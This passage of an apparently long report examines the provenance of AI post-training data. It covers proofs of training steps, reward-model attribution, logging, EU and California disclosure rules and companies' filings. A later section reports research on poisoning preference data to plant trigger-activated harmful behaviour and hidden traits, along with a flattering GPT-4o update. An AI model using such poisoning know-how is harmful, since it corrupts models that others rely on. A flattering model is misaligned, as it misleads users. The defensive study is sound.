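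2. At each training step, the developer draws a batch of examples. It can use a public random seed, so that an auditor can repeat the selection, or keep the selection secret and prove that every example belongs to the committed dataset.
3. The developer produces a proof that it calculated the step according to the plan. The proof also connects the fingerprints of the model before and after the step, so nobody can skip a step or insert an extra one.
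4. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into one, which the auditor checks against the published fingerprints.

Proving a training step took 16.8 seconds with a LoRA correction of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds with rank 16, for texts of 2,048 tokens. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so at rank 8 the proofs would take about 14.6 hours if the developer made them one after another. A laptop took only about 181 milliseconds to verify the final proof, which was 4.1 megabytes.

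The method slightly reduced the model's quality, because the proof system needs simplified arithmetic. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2–3%. Doubling the length of the texts more than doubled the proving time. Akgül and colleagues don't consider the method ready for production use when every weight is trained. They trained the model on demonstrations and describe preference training only as a possible extension. A proof for RLHF would also have to cover the answers the policy wrote and the reward model's scores for them.

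Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that an annotator chose a label honestly. If an annotator secretly copied a chatbot's choice, the metadata would still list the source as human, and the developer would hash that false entry. The proof would confirm that training used exactly this label. In the landlord's deposit example, it would confirm that the developer had trained on preferences for a made-up deadline. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that automatic provenance records are "only as good as what pipelines expose".

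A developer could also remove embarrassing examples before it publishes the commitment, or commit to several datasets and announce only the one that gave the best model. The proof covers only the training after the declared starting point, so it doesn't show where a hidden trait came from if the starting model already had it.

Collecting evidence earlier can narrow some of these gaps. A vendor could sign each judgement when the annotator submits it, so that the developer couldn't alter it later without detection. An auditor could then use the signature to check which account submitted the judgement and when, but not whether the person behind the account read both answers.

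### What happens to the link in a reward model

In DPO, each training update uses particular preference pairs, so a developer can log which pairs contributed to which update. Training with a reward model lacks this direct connection, because the reward model learns from the whole collection of preferences and then scores new answers that no annotator has seen. The update to the policy depends on the score, which doesn't identify the labels that influenced it.

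Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of emails that are equal except that one cites a legal deadline, and they choose that one 60 times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, citing the deadline adds log(60/40), or 0.41, to an email's reward. Removing one of the 60 choices lowers this to log(59/40), or 0.39. Each of the 60 annotators who chose the email with the deadline contributed to the reward, but no single annotator is responsible for it.

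The calculation can't be reversed either. A set of 1,000 pairs with 600 choices for the deadline would also give 0.41. Someone who sees only the score can't work out how many labels produced it or who made them. If the developer adds this reward to others for safety and length, even the 0.41 can't be recovered from the total alone.

To estimate how one preference label affected the policy's behaviour, a developer would have to follow its influence through two training processes:

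effect of label on behaviour = (effect of label on reward model) × (effect of reward model on policy) × (effect of policy on behaviour).

Min and colleagues estimate the first factor using the reward model's loss on chosen examples. The second is harder to estimate because the policy generates its own training data. A small change in the reward model can make the policy write different answers, which receive different scores and lead to different answers at the next step. After thousands of steps, the result may depend on chance as well as on the original label. An influence function for ordinary training assumes a fixed dataset, so it can't simply be applied to the whole process.

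Feedback from verifiers and teachers is easier to trace, provided the developer keeps the right records. The reward for a failed unit test can be traced to that test, and in on-policy distillation each token's reward comes from a particular teacher. But if that teacher learned from a reward model, tracing the feedback further back runs into the same problem.

### What a developer would have to log

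A developer can't recover a missing link later by analysing the model more carefully. Chang and Zhu (2026) give an argument for this in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*. Suppose two sources could each have produced the same training example. If the stored example, the list of training data, the training run and the model's behaviour are identical in both cases, any method that uses only these must give the same answer in both, so it can't be right each time.

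Chang and Zhu audited a project that generates synthetic Japanese speech about handing over the care of patients. They could connect fixed lists of training clips to particular training runs and their outputs, but couldn't connect every clip to the exact system that had made it. The project had recorded the generating models under names that the provider could later assign to newer versions. It also hadn't recorded the version of the speech software for each clip, or the version of the prompt that told a model how to check the content.

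Applied to preferences and a reward model, their recommendations would require something like the following log.

| Stage | What to log |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answers | A permanent identifier and fingerprint for each text, its source and rights, and the exact version and settings of any model that wrote or edited it |
| Judgement | The original verdict, the time, a code for the annotator or the judge's exact version, and the version and author of the instructions or rubric |
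| Selection | Every filter and its version, the judgements it removed, and how the developer combined several opinions |
| Reward model | A fixed list of the training pairs, their order, the starting checkpoint, the settings and the random seed |
| Policy update | The prompt and the policy's answer, the policy checkpoint, the reward model's version, each separate reward before weighting, the weights, and the size of the penalty for drifting |
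| Behaviour | The tested checkpoint, its standing instructions, the prompt, the sampling settings and the full output |

The log also has to record what kind of connection each one is. For example, it has to show whether a model wrote an answer or checked it, and whether "reviewed by a person" means that the person made the judgement or only looked at a sample.

With such a log, the developer that discovered the faulty deadlines could train a second reward model without the affected pairs, then use both models to score the answers the policy wrote during training. If the scores hardly differ, the faulty labels probably had little effect. If emails with deadlines get much less reward from the second model, the developer has found a likely cause and knows which updates it affected.

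Rescoring takes much less compute than repeating the training, but it covers only the answers the policy wrote. With the corrected reward model, the policy might have developed differently after the first few hundred steps. To measure the full effect, the developer would have to train the policy again with each reward model, preferably several times, because two runs can differ even when the labels are the same.

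## What do strict provenance requirements cost, and what do they achieve?

A developer can keep a log like this without giving up any data. Stricter rules require it to publish where its data came from, or forbid it from using some data. A rule's drawbacks and benefits depend on what it requires.

### Six kinds of requirement

| Requirement | Harm it addresses | Harm that remains | Data it excludes |
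|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Secrecy about sources | Errors in individual labels | None directly, though a developer may drop data it doesn't want to list |
| Cleared rights | Use of texts or chats without permission | Wrong or biased labels from people who gave permission | Data with an unclear licence, and outputs of models whose terms forbid the use |
| Human-only labels | Biases that judges and teacher models pass on | Biases that people share, and annotators' secret use of AI | AI feedback and distilled data |
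| Approved teachers only | Hidden traits of an unknown model | Hidden traits of an approved model | Data from any model the developer hasn't vetted |
| Verified answers only | Wrong answers where a program can check them | Faulty tests, and cheating that passes them | Most advice, writing and conversation |
| A named source for every record | Errors that nobody can trace | Errors by the named source | Older datasets and mixtures with gaps in their records |

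A developer that accepted only datasets with known licences would have had to reject most of the popular datasets in the audit by Longpre and colleagues. If it had paid for similar research into the licences, it would still have had to reject almost a third.

Replacing private chats with synthetic versions, which developers sometimes hope will avoid the problem of rights, can still expose private details. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is inherently private, because the model that generates it can reproduce details of the records it learned from. They recommend using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result, and tracking the lineage of the synthetic data.

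Requiring that all labels come from people is the most expensive requirement. At the prices Lambert estimates, having people label the 26 million preference pairs that the Skywork team kept would cost between $26 million and $260 million, compared with less than $260,000 for AI labels. A developer that paid for human judgements also couldn't be sure that people had made them.

A rule that allowed only verified answers would have removed nearly all the feedback used to train Tülu 3, which had about a hundred times as many preference pairs as prompts with a verifiable reward.

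Companies also restrict which sources annotators may consult. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, apparently from the vendor Surge AI, of websites that gig workers should use or avoid while helping to train Claude. The list controlled what the workers read, but they could still misjudge an answer based on an approved page.

### What the EU requires

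The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and sets a "common minimal baseline". The template's three sections cover the model in general, the sources of data, and how the provider processed the data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the level of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets.

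The rule covers post-training data. The AI Office (2025), the Commission body that supervises these models, said in a presentation of its plans that the summary should cover every source from pre-training to fine-tuning.

A provider must state whether it created AI-generated training data or had someone else create it, and whether the data was text, images or something else. It must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and give information about any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. Rightsholders and campaign groups had asked for the "data-cleaning standards", but the form has no field for them. It also has no field for annotators, judges, rubrics or verifiers, though a provider can describe these under "other sources of data".

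A company that modifies someone else's model has to summarise only the data it used for the modification and refer to the original, according to REVERA's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*. Readers therefore have to follow a model's lineage from one summary to the next, and some of those summaries may not be published yet. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish theirs, as Maynard explains on a personal blog.

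The Commission has been able to enforce the rule for newer models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

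### What California requires

California's AB 2013, codified in *Civil Code section 3111*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post documentation of their training data, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets, before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. The law covers systems and substantial modifications released since the start of 2022. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs.

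California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information on 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, any licences or personal information, and how the developer cleaned the data. The law requires less disclosure about synthetic data than the EU does. Developers must say whether they used it, but don't have to name the model that generated it. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

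xAI is challenging the law in court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and to give up trade secrets without compensation, and that the law is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI during the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and no court has yet made a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

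A separate proposal, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), deals with copyrighted training material, and the state Senate was still amending it in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that an OpenAI representative asked legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

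### What developers have filed

The threat of fines seems to have had some effect in Europe. When OpenAI, Google and Mistral released new models in the second half of 2025, they gave only brief descriptions of the training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that its researchers think still need one.

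OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 show how much a reader can learn about post-training from these filings.

| Subject | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models | General types, such as "large language models", plus unnamed Anthropic models that aren't on the market |
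| Users | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions of users who send feedback or allow training, and possibly employees' use of internal models |
| Paid people | Vendors and experienced professionals who create data | No mention |
| Preference data | No mention | Listed as part of reinforcement learning, without saying who made the judgements |
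| Judges, rubrics and verifiers | No mention | No mention |

OpenAI's list of models is already useful to someone evaluating GPT-6 Astra, who now has a reason not to choose GPT-5.6 as the judge, since a judge may favour a model trained on its outputs. Anthropic's summary doesn't help evaluators in this way, because it mentions preference data but not whether the preferences came from annotators, users or a model. In the deposit example, a reader could not have learned from either kind of disclosure that a rubric existed, let alone that one of its lines was wrong.

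The California filings can be even shorter. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five paragraphs. It mentions users, "human trainers and researchers" and synthetic data, but doesn't name any dataset or any model used to generate the synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their filings on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

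Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the style of Anthropic's California filing shows a model wrote it, though that alone wouldn't make the filing inaccurate.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, fills one of the gaps by including a section on crowd workers, whom the EU summary for Opus 5 doesn't mention. The card is no more specific than that summary about the training data, which it describes as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In the equivalent section of its 2025 card for Claude 4, Anthropic says that paid workers helped with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A reader who wants to know whether people judged the preference data therefore has to combine documents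 about different models.

The Dublin researchers grade each EU summary for transparency and usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 received C and D+. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family received B and C+, and the small French company Pleias received A+ for both. In August the researchers complained that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that phrases such as "may use" left readers unsure what a company had done. The grades mainly reflect how well a summary helps people exercise their rights, such as copyright, so a good grade doesn't mean that anyone could trace a faulty preference label.

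### Does restricting data make models worse?

Documented and undocumented datasets usually also differ in size, subject and format, so comparing models trained on them doesn't isolate the effect of provenance. A fair test would start with one large dataset and train three models: one on everything, one without the records whose source is unknown, and one without an equal number of records picked at random. Suppose the three score 70, 65 and 68. Having less data lowered the score by 2 points, and losing those particular records lowered it by another 3. No published study appears to have done this with post-training data.

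The Allen Institute's Dolci datasets, released with its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, are among the best-documented examples. The institute reported that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. A developer can evidently document its data openly and still produce a strong model, but the two models also differed in their earlier training, so we can't tell from this result what Dolci contributed.

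Dolci's documentation also traces some of its data to models whose own training data is undisclosed. For many of its preference pairs, the institute took the better answer from a large Qwen3 model and the worse one from a very small one. Readers can see this in the documentation, but they can't see what Alibaba trained Qwen3 on. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on the output of such models adds a second layer of uncertainty about sources. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron post-training data has a similar limit. It lists a generating model and a licence for each example, which satisfies a rule that every record must have a named source, but some of those models also have undisclosed training data.

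The Skywork team's test of public datasets comes closest to a comparison for human preferences. Using only Nvidia's HelpSteer3, which is openly licensed and well documented, would have lowered the score by about one point compared with using the best single dataset, but the datasets also differed in size and subject.

Evidence on permissive licences comes mostly from datasets for text prediction. *MixtureVitae* (2026) combines public-domain and permissively licensed text with some government works and other material that its creators consider low-risk. It also includes instruction and reasoning data. To compare it with other datasets, the researchers trained models of the same design on equal numbers of tokens from each. At 1.7 billion parameters, MixtureVitae did better than FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web dataset, and came close to DCLM, a stronger one. Other permissive datasets did worse,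 so the instruction and reasoning data probably explains much of MixtureVitae's advantage, and a less restricted dataset could include similar data.

*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at Pleias and several universities, shows the same difficulty more clearly. The researchers generated a dataset called SYNTH from about 58,000 documented Wikipedia articles. They then trained three identical 600-million-parameter models with nearly equal computing power, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The Wikipedia and PDF models also received some post-training so that they could answer in the required format. The SYNTH model scored 16–17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 points higher on open-ended ones.

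SYNTH and the plain Wikipedia dataset both have well-documented source texts, so provenance can't explain the gap between them. The format of the data is a better explanation, because SYNTH turns the articles into questions, answers and reasoning. The two other models scored within about a point of each other on the multiple-choice tests, although one saw only Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times. This is only weak evidence that a narrow, documented source does little harm to performance, because both models were at chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the tests may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

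Because their source was narrow, the SYNTH models did much worse than comparable open models on some tests where broad knowledge of the web helps. SYNTH also depends indirectly on undisclosed sources, since the models that generated it had learned from a frontier model's outputs.

### How little bad data is needed?

Rules about sources can also protect a model from poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds bad examples to its training data. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who corrupts preference labels so that a secret trigger in the prompt makes the model accept harmful requests. Corrupting 0.5% of the labels reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The attacker had to corrupt about 5% for the behaviour to survive reinforcement learning and appear reliably in the policy, so training with a separate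 reward model gave some protection.

DPO may give less protection against poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues found in 2024 that corrupting 0.5% of the pairs could be enough if the attacker chose them carefully.

Developers with large datasets could take false comfort from these percentages. In 2025, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple hidden behaviour in any of them, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In a set of a million examples, 0.5% would be 5,000, whereas 250 is 0.025%. The planted behaviours were simple, and the same number may not apply to preference labels or to much larger models, but adding clean data is not a dependable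 defence.

Filtering by content can catch some bad examples, such as the bad career advice in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues. A reversed preference label is harder to catch because both answers may be ordinary text, and the choice looks like an honest mistake or an unusual opinion. In the subliminal learning experiments, filtering failed because the text contained nothing suspicious.

A record of sources lets a developer look for patterns across everything one person or model supplied, and remove all of it if the source later proves bad, without recognising each bad example. The developer can also limit how much it takes from each source. In Anthropic's 2022 project, the main annotators at first supplied an average of about 4% of the data each, so a single dishonest annotator could have exceeded the 0.5% that damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward model. If no one may supply more than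 0.1% of the labels, reaching 0.5% takes at least five people.

This protection depends on the accounts being independent. Fifty annotators who secretly copy the same chatbot may pass every identity check and still act as one source. Approving a source also doesn't make its signals good. The ChatGPT users who rewarded flattery were real users, and an approved teacher may have a hidden trait that nobody has tested for. A developer therefore needs to test the trained model as well as set rules about where its data comes from.

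### Who bears the cost of strict rules?

Critics argue that strict rules favour rich companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and record-keeping over large revenues. AB 2013 makes no exception for small developers. xAI argues instead that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. The company said in a court filing that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

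In Europe, disclosure alone doesn't appear to be too difficult for small organisations. The best grades in the Dublin tracker went to Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, well ahead of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These projects had chosen openness from the start, so writing a summary was presumably easier for them than for a company with years of poorly recorded data. The criticism applies much more strongly to rules that exclude data. A rich company can buy licences and pay for millions of human judgements, but a university barred from using AI feedback may have no affordable substitute.

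Strict rules could also slow safety work. Researchers discovered subliminal learning by training student models on the outputs of deliberately biased and misaligned teacher models. A rule allowing only approved teachers would forbid such experiments unless it exempted research. A developer that needs new labels to correct a harmful behaviour might also have to wait for legal clearance. But urgent fixes don't always need new data, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update by restoring the previous version.

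Supporters of disclosure reply that, without it, outsiders have to trust what developers say. If a company says that no misaligned model helped to train its new one, an auditor can test how the new model behaves, but can't check the claim without knowing which models the company used as teachers and judges. California's lawyers argue that the summaries help people to compare systems and work out where their biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief to the appeals court, argues that large technology companies control information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. But at the hearing, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

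The existing summaries don't give supporters most of what they want. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the California law "modest on its face". A company can comply with it without identifying any teacher model. But demanding much more public detail would strengthen the trade secrets objection.

Confidential inspection avoids part of this conflict. Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including where their data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it. Officials can request this documentation without showing it to competitors. The public then has to trust the officials, who depend on the records the company kept. If those records label the data only as "human feedback", officials can trace it little further than the public can.
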